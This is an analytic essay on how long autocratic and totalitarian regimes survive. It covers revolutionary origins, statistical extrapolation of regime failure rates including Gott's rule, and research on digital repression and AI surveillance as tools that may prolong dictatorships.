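They define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, with mass mobilisation and the collapse of the state, followed by a rapid attempt to remake society. Among the 355 autocracies since 1900 in the Geddes data, plus two governments too short-lived to be in it, they found twenty that came out of such a revolution. Most were communist or otherwise left-wing, but they also include Iran's Islamic Republic and the first Taliban government. Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy don't qualify, because Hitler and Mussolini took office through existing institutions and the state never collapsed.

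According to Levitsky and Way, 71% of revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the others. If the risk of a regime ending was constant over time, it was about 1.1% a year for revolutionary regimes and 5.5% for the others. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) gave average lifespans of nearly 40 years and 15 years, respectively.

Levitsky and Way argue that revolution makes a regime durable indirectly, by provoking its enemies. New revolutionary governments are usually weak, but they seize property, attack religion or try to export their revolution, and this starts wars. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. A regime that survives comes out of it with three advantages:

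- Its leaders stay united, because they have a common enemy and treat defection as treason.
- It has a new army and police, built from scratch and run by its own fighters. Stalin purged 90% of his top officers in 1937 and 1938 without facing a coup, and soldiers overthrew only two of the twenty regimes.
- The war has destroyed the landowners, churches, rival parties and other groups around which an opposition could form.

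War can also destroy the regime. Finland's revolutionary government of 1918 and Hungary's of 1919 lasted only months, and foreign armies removed the Khmer Rouge and the Taliban. The regimes in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau were more moderate and made fewer enemies, but Levitsky and Way think this made them less stable. Soldiers overthrew the regimes in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau.

The 71% excludes Finland and Hungary because the dataset only includes governments that were in power on the 1 January after they began, and neither was. Including them lowers the figure to about 64%, which is the better figure for judging how long a newly founded revolutionary regime will last.

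A more basic problem is that something that existed before the revolution might explain both the revolution and the regime's long life. Levitsky and Way answer that revolutions happen where states are weak or defeated, which ought to make the next regime fragile. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address selection. War may destroy the weaker revolutionary regimes and leave the stronger ones, without making any of them stronger. The milder regimes are some evidence against selection, since they escaped such wars and were still less stable, but there are only three of them.

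The book's statistics come from *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, an article co-written with Jean Lachapelle and Adam Casey (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020). Its supplement shows how much the result depends on a few long-lived regimes. With Mexico excluded and regime type controlled for, revolutionary regimes had a 57% lower risk of breakdown. With the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam also excluded, the reduction is 46% and could be due to chance. Excluding Cuba and Algeria as well lowers it to 29%. This is a harsh test, since any group looks less durable without its longest-lived members, but those regimes are most of the reason to think a totalitarian regime could last a century.

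A review of the book *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023) raises a different doubt, that communist rule may produce the three advantages with or without a revolution. Only six of the twenty revolutionary regimes fully developed all three. Five of these were unquestionably communist, and whether the sixth, Angola, was communist is disputed. Levitsky and Way also left nine communist regimes off their revolutionary list because foreign powers controlled them. Six of these were in Eastern Europe, where there had been no revolution from below, and the reviewer judges that all of those six except Poland's developed the three advantages anyway.

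Lachapelle and colleagues had partly tested this by controlling for both factors and regime type. Revolutionary origins were associated with a 64% lower risk of breakdown, and communist rule with a 47% lower risk. Both seem to matter, but the two groups overlap too much to separate their effects cleanly.

Among the fifteen communist regimes, the link between revolutionary origins and survival depends heavily on which regimes are counted as revolutionary. Six are on Levitsky and Way's list of revolutionary regimes, and three of those six survive, compared with two of the other nine. A gap at least that large in favour of the revolutionary group would occur by chance about 29% of the time. The reviewer notes that scholars usually call Mongolia, North Korea and Laos revolutionary too. If those three are added, five of the nine revolutionary regimes survive and none of the other six do, a result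 that would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

### How revolutionary regimes age

Levitsky and Way don't expect these advantages to last forever. Unity among the leaders fades first, as the threat recedes, the founders die, and careers and patronage replace the old loyalties. Party control of the army lasts much longer, as does the surveillance system, which in China has grown stronger.

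A revolutionary regime loses the willingness to shoot large numbers of people in public as its founding generation dies. Officers who fought in a revolution are more likely to give such orders, and their soldiers are more likely to obey. In China in 1989, veterans of the Long March of the 1930s were still alive and helped to unite the party behind the Tiananmen crackdown. The Soviet Union's founding generation had died long before then. An unpublished study that Levitsky and Way cite found that Soviet forces used much less violence against protests after the mid-1960s, and by the late 1980s the leadership had trouble getting them to act at all.

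This would make the failure rate of a revolutionary regime rise with age, so a rate estimated from its first fifty years would be too low for its second fifty. Levitsky and Way base the idea mainly on the regimes in Mexico and the Soviet Union, which fell after 85 and 74 years. The surviving regimes don't yet fit this pattern. North Korea's passed the Soviet regime's age in 2022 and China's passed it in 2023, both under leaders born after the regime was founded.

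## Projecting survival from decades to a thousand years

No totalitarian regime has lasted eighty years, so any estimate of the chance that one would last a thousand depends mostly on the failure rate assumed for centuries nobody has observed. There are several standard statistical methods for extrapolating that rate. Starting from the same fifty-year survival figure, they give estimates ranging from about one in 27 to less than one in a quadrillion.

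### What a constant rate requires

If the annual failure rate h never changes, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is exp(−1,000h).

| Annual failure rate | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (all postwar autocracies) | 9% | less than 1 in 10^21 |
| 2% | 37% | 2 in a billion |
| 1.2% (fifteen communist regimes) | 55% | 6 in a million |
| 0.3% | 86% | 5% |
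| 0.07% | 97% | 50% |

A small error in the annual failure rate produces a very large error in the chance of surviving a thousand years. Lowering the rate from 2% to 1% raises the chance of surviving 50 years from 37% to 61%, but it multiplies the chance of surviving a thousand years by about 22,000. Few estimates of regime failure are accurate enough to separate 1% from 2%. The rate for postwar monarchies, for example, could easily be from 1% to 3.5%.

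To have a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime must face a collapse risk of no more than about 0.3% a year. Caplan's 5% estimate requires a risk at least that low, because it also includes the chance that a world totalitarian government arises at all. That limit covers all causes of collapse combined. Rule changes by insiders alone ended about 0.4% of postwar autocracies each year. A regime that faced only this risk would have a 2% chance of lasting a thousand years.

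Rates near 0.3% a year have occurred historically. The 168 empires in Ciliberti's data ended at about 0.34% a year. At that rate, about six would be expected to last more than a thousand years, and at least five did. The constant-rate formula therefore worked well for empires, even over a millennium, but an empire can contain many regimes.

A regime's chance of survival depends on the sum of its annual failure rates, so the rate can vary from year to year. For a regime to have a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years, those rates can add up to no more than about 3. Communist regimes fell at a rate of about 20% a year from 1989 to 1993, which adds up to 1 over the five years. One such period would use up a third of that total.

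### A failure rate that changes with age

The Weibull model is a common way to let the rate rise or fall as a regime gets older. Its survival curve is

S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k)

Here b is the age at which 37% of regimes are still in power, and k determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Each doubling of a regime's age multiplies its failure rate by 2^(k−1), so the rate drops by 29% when k is 0.5 and doubles when k is 2.

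If 17% of regimes reach their fiftieth year, the chance of a regime reaching its thousandth is about 4 in 10^16 with k at 1, about 1 in 2,800 with k at 0.5, and about 1 in 10^69 with k at 1.5.

Earlier research found that regimes are most fragile when young, which suggests a falling failure rate (k below 1). Levitsky and Way's account of revolutionary regimes, which weaken as their founders die, suggests a rising one (k above 1). The same regime could follow both patterns at different ages, but a Weibull rate cannot fall and then rise, so a curve fitted to a regime's safer middle decades would miss any later rise.

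### Hidden differences between regimes

The postwar average of 4.9% a year combines regimes with very different risks, and such a mixture matters far more over a thousand years than over twenty. Suppose 90% of new regimes are fragile and fail at 5% a year, while 10% are durable and fail at 0.1%. Neither rate ever changes. The share still in power after t years is

S(t) = 0.9 × exp(−0.05t) + 0.1 × exp(−0.001t)

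This gives about 17% after 50 years and 3.7% after 1,000. The table follows 1,000 such regimes.

| Age | Fragile regimes left | Durable regimes left | Failure rate of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 25 | 258 | 98 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 74 | 95 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 6 | 90 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0 | 82 | 0.1% |

The group's rate falls by more than 90% in the first century because the fragile regimes drop out. In this example, regimes don't learn how to survive and people don't get used to them, though someone who saw only the last column might conclude otherwise.

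*Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes an imaginary medical trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered gene that makes them five times as likely to die in any short period. After five years, only 21 of the 173 survivors in the untreated group are carriers, so the group's death rate has fallen even though no patient's own risk has changed. The failure rate at each age therefore describes those who have survived to that age, and it shouldn't be read as a risk that every member shares.

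A new regime's prospects depend on why the rate of collapse falls with age. If regimes become safer as they age, a new one has to get through its dangerous early decades however it is built. If some regimes are more durable from the start, one founded with the durable traits has a low risk of collapse from its first day. In the example, a durable regime has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, ten times the figure for a new regime of unknown type.

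### Four curves through the same fifty years

The constant, Weibull and mixed models can give similar survival estimates for the first fifty years and very different ones after that. In the table, all three are set so that 17% of regimes last fifty years. The mixed model, in the third row, assumes that each regime has its own constant rate of ending, with the rates spread evenly between zero and 11.8% a year.

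| Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant rate of 3.6% | 70% | 41% | 17% | 4 in 10^16 |
| Weibull with k = 0.87 | 64% | 38% | 17% | 4 in 10^11 |
| Rates spread evenly | 59% | 32% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 90% at 5%, 10% at 0.1% | 64% | 36% | 17% | 3.7% |

Even if researchers had followed 280 regimes for fifty years from their founding, each of the shorter-term figures would have a margin of error of four to six percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish the Weibull curve from the last row, although their thousand-year projections differ by a factor of about a billion.

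The mixed model's long-run projection also depends almost entirely on the durable tenth. If those regimes failed at 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%, the share of all regimes reaching fifty years would drop only from 17% to 15%, but the share reaching a thousand would drop from 3.7% to 0.07%. If they never failed, the fifty-year share would still be 17%, and 10% of all regimes would last forever.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before most of the patients have died, and they can sometimes check their forecasts later. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) shows that standard models can all fit the trial data well and still give very different long-term forecasts. In *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, seven models fitted to data from the same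 breast cancer patients estimated average survival over the next 30 years at between 7.5 and 14.3 years.

The medical counterpart of a group of regimes that never fall is the "cure fraction", the share of patients whose disease will never return. Latimer and Adler warn that estimating it reliably from short-term data is difficult and perhaps impossible. When Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence appraised one cancer treatment, the estimated cure fraction varied by 35 percentage points between models.

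Comparisons with real outcomes show how quickly survival forecasts lose accuracy as they extend further beyond the data. *Comparing Survival Extrapolation within All-Cause and Relative Survival Frameworks* tested forecasts for 15 groups of Swedish cancer patients. With two or three years of data, no model came within one percentage point of actual ten-year survival for more than four groups. With five years of data, the best model did so for seven. Those forecasts covered at most five times the span of the data, while projecting from 65 years to a thousand covers about fifteen times the span.

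Extrapolating a falling rate is especially risky. In *General Population Mortality Adjustment in Survival Extrapolation of Cancer Trials*, Weibull curves fitted to short-term data implied that people with early-stage cancer would eventually outlive comparable people in the general population. Doctors can correct that mistake because they know how often people die of other causes, but political scientists have no comparable data on the lowest failure rate a regime can reach.

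### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how much longer something will last from its age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) reprints his account of how he came up with it. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. If there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall's remaining life would be three times its age at the start of that period and a third of its age at the end. So Gott gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

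He published the rule in *Nature* in 1993. In general form, something of age A has this chance of lasting at least F more years:

A / (A + F)

North Korea's regime is 78 years old, so the rule gives it a 78/1,078 chance, or about 7%, of lasting another thousand years. It also gives the regime an even chance of lasting another 78 years, and a 95% chance of lasting between 2 and about 3,040 more years.

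The rule sets a regime's annual failure rate at one divided by its age in years. North Korea's rate would be about 1.3% now, close to the 1.2% average for communist regimes, and would fall to 0.1% by the regime's thousandth year. If the rate stayed at 1.3%, the chance of lasting another thousand years would be about 3 in a million, so nearly all of the 7% comes from assuming that the rate keeps falling as the regime ages.

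The rule's estimate also depends on the starting date. China's present regime is 77 years old, which gives it a 7% chance of lasting another thousand years. Counting Chinese autocracy as unbroken since the first emperor in 221 BCE would give it a 69% chance. The rule is also of little use for a regime that doesn't exist yet. After its first year in power, a future totalitarian government would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of lasting another thousand years.

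### The Lindy effect

Gott's rule is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer in future. The name comes from a New York deli where, in a story from the 1960s, people talked about how long comedians' careers would last. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that writers have used the name for several different claims. Each gives North Korea's regime a different chance of another thousand years:

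- If the median remaining life always equals the present age, as in Gott's rule, the chance is 7%.
- If the mean remaining life always equals the present age, it is 0.5%.
- If a regime's strength wanders up and down at random and the regime ends when it drops below some minimum, the chance is 27%.

Ord points out that the first two can't both be true. The mean version gives the lower figure because a few extremely long survivors would pull the mean far above the median.

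The writer Nassim Taleb presents the effect as a sign that things grow more robust as they survive shocks. Ord shows that it can also come from uncertainty about the failure rate. If a regime's failure rate is constant but unknown, each year of survival is evidence that the rate is low. When all rates up to some maximum are equally likely at the start, the long-run forecast approaches Gott's rule. The forecast can improve even if the regime is slowly weakening, as long as its failure rate doesn't rise exponentially.

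The Lindy effect can continue indefinitely only if a regime's yearly risk of ending can get arbitrarily close to zero. If every regime faces at least some minimum risk, the effect eventually fades and survival falls as it would under a constant risk. Foreign invasion or imposition ended about 0.2% of postwar autocracies a year. If no regime could get its risk below that figure, none would have more than a 14% chance of lasting another thousand years, however old it already was.

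### The case against Gott's rule

Gott tested the rule on 313 world leaders who were in power when his article appeared. According to Ord, 94% of them left office within the predicted 95% range, assuming none of the few still in power in 2016 would stay past age 100. All 42 New York plays that had closed by then also fell within their ranges.

These successes are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the 95% ranges are so wide. The top of each range is about 1,500 times as far away as the bottom. Ord also shows that if one predicts, in every year of people's lives, that they will live as long again as they already have, half of the predictions will be too long and half too short, even though the risk of death rises steeply in old age. But the predictions are usually far off, because they are much too short for babies and much too long for pensioners.

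The physicist Carlton Caves made the central objection to Gott's rule. He agrees that if someone picks a regime at random from those in power, without knowing its age, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of its life. But once its age is known, the forecast depends on how long regimes that reach that age usually last, and the random timing of the pick adds nothing. For example, we know from human lifespans that a woman turning 50 has less than an even chance of reaching 100, although Gott's rule would give her one.

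Caves chose six dogs that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, giving Gott odds of two to one. Gott replied that he didn't bet, and that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reported that all six had died. Singling out North Korea is a similar choice, since people are interested in its regime partly because it has lasted so long.

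Gott also defended the rule with a more formal argument. He first assumed that a lifespan of 10 to 100 years is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000. He then gave longer lifespans less weight, because the longer something lasts, the less likely a random visitor is to find it at any particular age. Caves replies that a random visitor is also more likely to come across something long-lived, and that the two effects cancel. By his calculation, the rule works only if long lifespans start with much less weight than Gott first assumed.

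Ord accepts a version of Gott's argument but warns that it depends on knowing nothing else about the thing being forecast. Caves's view is similar in practice, since he allows the rule when nobody can identify a relevant length of time. For regimes, there are several obvious ones, including a ruler's working life, the time it takes a founding generation to die, and the lifespans of similar regimes. The 7% for North Korea is therefore a poor forecast, useful mainly for showing how much a falling failure rate could matter.

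### What could tell the models apart

More records of the same kind would not be enough. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* (Balan and Putter, 2019) explains that when each case can end only once, hidden differences between cases and real changes in risk over time can produce identical data. Repeated events can separate the two. If a patient has several heart attacks, for example, doctors can see whether that patient's own risk is changing. Balan and Putter simulated groups of one to ten related events, and in the smaller groups a real change over time often looked like a hidden difference.

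A country can have many regimes, each of which ends only once. Djuve and colleagues' data cover more than 1,900 regimes in 197 polities, or nearly ten per polity on average. These data could show whether some countries are persistently unstable. They are less helpful on what makes a particular regime durable, because the longest-lived regimes leave little time for others in the same country, as in China, which has had only one since 1949.

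Repeated threats to the same regime would probably be more informative, since a regime can survive many coup attempts, mass protests and disputed successions. If attempts became rarer or weaker as individual regimes aged, that would suggest that regimes become safer with age. If each regime faced a steady level of threat but the levels differed between regimes, hidden differences would be the better explanation. Researchers could also record the traits of new regimes and predict which would last, but it would take fifty years to test a fifty-year prediction.

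Even very large samples don't guarantee an answer. The theory of hidden differences predicts that human death rates rise more slowly at the oldest ages, when only the most robust people are left. Most studies find this slowdown, but *Using a penalized likelihood to detect mortality deceleration* reports that some attempts to detect it in real data have failed.

The 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues studied from 1946 to 2010 are far too few to estimate a durable regime's yearly risk of ending. If a tenth of them were durable and all 28 had begun in 1946, about two would have ended by 2010 at a risk of 0.1% a year, and about five at 0.3%. Luck could easily produce that difference, but a durable regime would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years at the lower risk and a 5% chance at the higher one. An analyst also wouldn't know which 28 to count.

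Even if analysts could identify a group of regimes that all had the same constant annual rate of ending, they would need about 1,000 regime-years without an ending to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.3%, and about 4,300 to be equally confident that it was below 0.07%. The whole dataset contains 4,587 regime-years, during which 223 regimes ended. The five surviving communist regimes have gone only 165 regime-years without an ending since 1993. That record is consistent with any rate from zero to 1.8%, so the chance of surviving a thousand years could be anywhere from 100% to about one in 80 million.

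Those calculations also treat each regime-year as independent, a mistake that would have misled an analyst of communist regimes in 1988. Suppose instead that waves of collapse were the only danger, and that a future regime had a one-in-three chance of surviving each wave, matching the survival rate of the fifteen communist regimes. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 3 in 10^15 if waves came once every 20 years on average, the highest frequency compatible with the record since 1917, and 86% if they came once every 4,300 years, the lowest compatible frequency.

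## Studies of digital repression and regime survival

Digital repression is the use of the internet, social media or AI to watch, censor and punish citizens. If it makes autocracies last longer, regimes that use it heavily should already be falling less often than others. Researchers have found fairly good evidence that digital repression reduces protest, weaker evidence that it helps individual rulers, and very little evidence that it keeps regimes in power. Most of the data come from before 2020, when the tools were much less powerful than they are now.

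### Measuring digital repression

The broadest study is the 2020 paper in which Frantz and colleagues extended the Geddes data to 2017. They built an index of digital repression from country experts' ratings of six practices:

- censoring social media
- monitoring social media
- shutting down social media
- shutting down the internet
- blocking websites
- running social media platforms that the government controls.

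None of the six questions is about AI. Governments that do one of these things tend to do the others, so the ratings combine well into a single score. The average dictatorship scores 0.79 and the average democracy −0.51.

A government can score highly on digital repression with crude methods, because cutting off the internet takes little skill. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, repressed more than their technical ability would suggest. Frantz and colleagues therefore measured digital capacity separately, as whether a government could filter, shut down or regulate the internet if it wanted to.

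The index correlates only weakly with three outside datasets on shutdowns and website blocking, at 0.17 to 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Frantz and colleagues think this is partly because the other datasets count many local shutdowns, while the experts rated whole countries. Hindsight may also have biased the ratings, which first appeared in 2019 and go back to 2000, so the experts usually knew which regimes had already fallen.

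### Effects on protest

Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression deters protest by comparing each of 88 regimes with itself at different times between 2001 and 2017. They used the previous year's repression score so that a protest could not affect the score meant to explain it. In an average year, a regime had a 58% chance of facing at least one protest of 50 or more people. A one-point rise in the repression index, slightly less than the gap between the average democracy and the average dictatorship, lowered that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points.

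The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Estimates in the paper's appendix that use other statistical methods also show fewer protests, but the drop is 13 points in one and 35 in another.

Cambodia shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of digital repression in a single country. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés, set up a team to monitor the internet and gave itself power over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used a great deal of physical force against the protesters, which may have done more to stop them.

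*From the web to the streets* (2017) reports that internet use made protests more likely in authoritarian countries but not in democracies, where information already flowed fairly freely. This is compatible with the finding on repression, because the internet can help people organise even if a government's control of it makes organising harder.

When a regime's digital repression score rose, torture and political killings tended to rise too, probably because surveillance helps the police work out whom to arrest. In Egypt, the government put spying software on its opponents' phones and arrested at least 33 of them. Kailitz and Stockemer found that regimes using more state terror broke down more often, so any extra violence could cancel some of the benefit of having fewer protests.

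### Facial recognition in China

Police are likely to buy surveillance technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of places with and without it could make it look as if cameras cause unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AI-tocracy*. They matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition software. Unrest led the police to buy more of the software, mostly in the following three months.

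Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition software reduced unrest. Some weather makes unrest more likely, and it doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They found that such weather led to less unrest where police had already acquired more of the software. Software bought by public hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern places being calmer.

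The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of its first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Police forces that bought more facial recognition went on to hire fewer officers, and a larger share of their officers worked at desks.

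This is probably the best evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its population. But the counts of unrest come from news reports, so surveillance that frightened people out of talking to journalists would look the same as surveillance that prevented protests. Beraja and colleagues answer that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. The study also can't show that facial recognition keeps a regime in power, because China's regime didn't fall in any of the places or years they compared. They say they don't think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

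Surveillance may change how a regime rules more than how long it lasts. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that a dictator who doesn't know which citizens are dangerous has to keep the whole population content, for instance by spending on services that everyone can use. If surveillance lets him identify the most determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

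Xu tested this by comparing changes over time in parts of China with different levels of digital surveillance. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result as more targeted repression and a lower cost of buying support. On this account, surveillance can leave citizens worse off even if the regime would have survived without it.

Rutgers (2022) described later research in which Xu found that digital surveillance discourages people from taking part in politics. Because digital surveillance is unobtrusive, it can also expand quickly without much resistance. But Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that surveillance made people in China more compliant at first, then less so as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. An experiment lasting a few weeks or a study covering a few years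 could therefore overstate the effect of surveillance over several decades.

### Effects on leaders

A regime often outlives its ruler, so studies of how long rulers last don't measure how long regimes last. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) examined online disinformation in 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014. Rulers whose governments spread more of it were more likely to stay in office. Yoo and Moon think this is because disinformation helps a ruler against rivals within the elite, for example by justifying a purge or discouraging others from joining a plot.

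The result might partly reflect reverse causation, because a ruler who is already secure has more money and time for propaganda. It is also unclear whether disinformation that helped a ruler would help his regime. A leader who purges his rivals makes the regime more personal, and Geddes and colleagues found that this makes party-led regimes end sooner. Disinformation could therefore keep a party leader in office longer while making his party's rule less likely to outlast him.

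### Effects on regimes

Political scientists first looked for an effect of the internet itself. In *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, Rød and Weidmann studied autocracies from 1993 to 2010 and found that stricter press censorship went with slightly more internet use. A ten-point rise on a 100-point censorship scale went with an increase of about 0.3 percentage points in the share of people online. That increase is small, but on average only about 5% of people were online in the countries and years they studied. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if dictators feared the internet, since the strictest censors should then have been the slowest to expand it.

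They then tested whether having more people online made a move towards democracy more likely, and found no clear effect in either direction. A closer look at 2006 to 2010 gave a more worrying picture. Countries with below-average internet use had 11 moves towards democracy and none towards autocracy, while the others had seven and eight. ("Average" here is the median.)

This comparison doesn't show much, because countries with more internet users also differ in many other ways, including wealth. Rød and Weidmann also counted small improvements as moves toward democracy. Their list includes Myanmar in 2008 and Sudan in 2010, but in the extended Geddes data both countries' regimes stayed in power until at least 2017.

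The durability tests by Frantz and colleagues bear more directly on how long regimes last. Their main models include 35 regime endings in 929 regime-years from 2001 to 2017, or 3.8% a year, and leave out regimes that foreign armies overthrew. The table shows how a one-point rise in the index changed the annual failure rate in two of their tests, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published margins of error.

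| Comparison | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Between regimes | −1.2 percentage points | −2.4 to almost 0 |
| Within the same regime over time | −0.4 percentage points | −1.2 to +0.4 |

If the estimate from comparing different regimes is correct, digital repression would cut the annual failure rate from 3.8% to 2.6% and raise the median lifespan from about 18 years to 27. But that estimate is only borderline statistically significant, and two more conventional methods of comparing regimes show no clear effect. The regimes that repress most online may also have had stronger police forces and weaker oppositions to begin with. Comparing each regime with itself over time removes these lasting differences, and most of the effect disappears. One version of that test suggests that digital repression raises the risk of collapse, but the result is far too imprecise to take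 seriously.

Governments' capacity to control the internet predicted regime survival better than their use of digital repression did. A one-point increase in measured capacity was associated with a failure rate 2 percentage points lower when comparing different regimes, and 0.9 points lower when comparing the same regime over time. Both estimates are statistically significant. This suggests that competent governments tend to last, but the reason may be that they also collect taxes and pay their soldiers reliably.

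The lack of a clear result doesn't rule out a modest effect of digital repression, because 35 regime endings are too few to detect one. Frantz and colleagues would need about three and a half times as much data, with the same pattern, for their simplest estimate to be statistically significant. They suggest that twice as much would be enough, but the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

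A modest reduction in protest should have only a small effect on regime survival. Protests ended 23% of the regimes that fell from 2001 to 2017, or about 0.9% of the regimes in power each year. A drop in the chance of protest from 58% to 53% is a reduction of about a twelfth. If successful uprisings fell by the same proportion, the annual failure rate for all regimes would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even preventing every successful uprising would lower that rate only from 3.8% to 2.9% and raise the median lifespan from 18 years to about 24. These estimates leave out elections that governments called because of protests, so the full effect could be larger.

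### Do dictatorships now last 25 years?

The same three researchers, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, drew a much stronger conclusion in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an early 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that digital autocracies had become "far more durable" than both earlier dictatorships and those that used technology less. They reported that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, but for nearly 25 years since then.

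Neither the article nor the research paper, which gives almost the same figures, explains the calculation. Readers can check the figures against the start and end dates in the paper's chart of individual regimes.

| Regimes in the chart | Number | Median years in power by the end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended between 2000 and 2017 | 36 | 10.5 |
| Still in power | 53 | 31 |
| All | 89 | 26 |

The figure of nearly 25 years therefore seems to include regimes that were still in power. The earlier figure of ten years probably doesn't, since it is well below the 14-year median that Geddes and colleagues reported for postwar regimes. If so, the comparison is between the full lifespans of regimes that had ended and the ages of regimes that were mostly still in power. Regimes that ended after 2000 had a median lifespan of 10.5 years, so lifespans hardly changed when only regimes that had ended are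 compared.

The age of surviving regimes can rise even if none of them has become safer. If new autocracies replace fallen ones for many years, and every regime faces a constant 5% annual risk of falling, the median age of those in power settles at about 14 years. If no new autocracies then appear for a decade, the median age rises to 24, although each regime's annual risk is still 5%. Something like this seems to have happened after 2000, as only eight of the 53 regimes in power at the end of 2017 had begun since then.

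The annual failure rate is a better guide to durability. It was 4.9% from 1946 to 2010 and 3.8% from 2001 to 2017, which raises the implied median lifespan from 14 years to 18. So autocracies have probably become somewhat more durable, but by much less than the jump from ten to 25 years suggests.

Even that smaller change may not be due to technology. Military regimes fail at about 13% a year, and they have become much rarer. If all other autocracies failed at 3% a year, a fall in military regimes' share of autocracies from 38% to 10% would by itself lower the overall failure rate from 6.8% to 4%. The timing also fits a digital explanation poorly. Djuve and colleagues date the recent decline in regime breakdown to 1995, while Kendall-Taylor and colleagues themselves say digital tools began to spread widely in 2000.

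Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also pointed out that 37 of 91 dictatorships fell between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had higher average levels of digital repression. The chart shows the same pattern, with 15 of the 20 lowest-scoring regimes falling in that period but only three of the 20 highest. Some of this gap is due to timing, because six of those 15, including Mexico's and Taiwan's, ended in 2000, before they had much chance to build up digital controls. Several of the 15 lost elections they had allowed to be fairly competitive. A government willing to risk losing an election is probably less inclined to censor the internet, so its low score may be a sign of its openness rather than the reason it fell.

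High scores have not guaranteed survival either. Six of the 20 regimes that repressed most online have ended since 2000. Tunisia's regime had the third-highest score, above China's, and protesters brought it down in January 2011. Egypt's, which ranked twentieth, lost its president to protests a few weeks later. Iraq's fell to a foreign invasion. The other three have fallen since 2017. Soldiers overthrew Sudan's regime in 2019 during mass protests, and in 2024 a student-led uprising ended Bangladesh's and insurgents ended Syria's.

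### Limits on what AI can tell a dictator

A government that uses a system to predict who will cause trouble has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the calibration dilemma. If the threshold is low, the police punish many harmless people, which may turn them against the government, but if it is high, real opponents escape notice. They argue that rulers tend to swing between the two, tightening control and then abruptly loosening it, and give China as an example.

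The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare. If a city of a million people has 1,000 of them, a system that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. A stricter setting might catch only 60% of the opponents and flag 0.1% of the others, which would cut the false alarms to 999 but leave 400 opponents free to organise. A more accurate system eases this trade-off. Some rulers may not mind false alarms much, since arresting harmless people can frighten everyone else.

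Repression can also spoil the information that AI needs, which the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem". An AI censor learns from examples of what people write, but people who fear punishment avoid writing what they think. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that more repression therefore leaves less useful information to learn from. His argument extends to AI Kuran's point that frightened citizens hide their opinions from the government as well as from one another.

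Yang tested the idea with an experiment on Chinese censorship data. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. The drop was larger in crises, when people start saying what they really think. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem. If this holds more widely, the software would work worst when a regime most needed it. But Yang measured accuracy in censoring text, and recognising protesters' faces doesn't depend on what they have written.

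Yang finds that a government can reduce this problem by training its software on what people write in freer countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also discusses using posts from platforms such as X and Facebook, but considers this only a partial remedy. People inside a censored country keep inventing puns and code words, and may discuss politics differently from people abroad. A totalitarian world government, the case Caplan fears most, would have no free countries to collect new examples from, although it could still use old ones.

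## Whether advanced AI removes the causes of collapse

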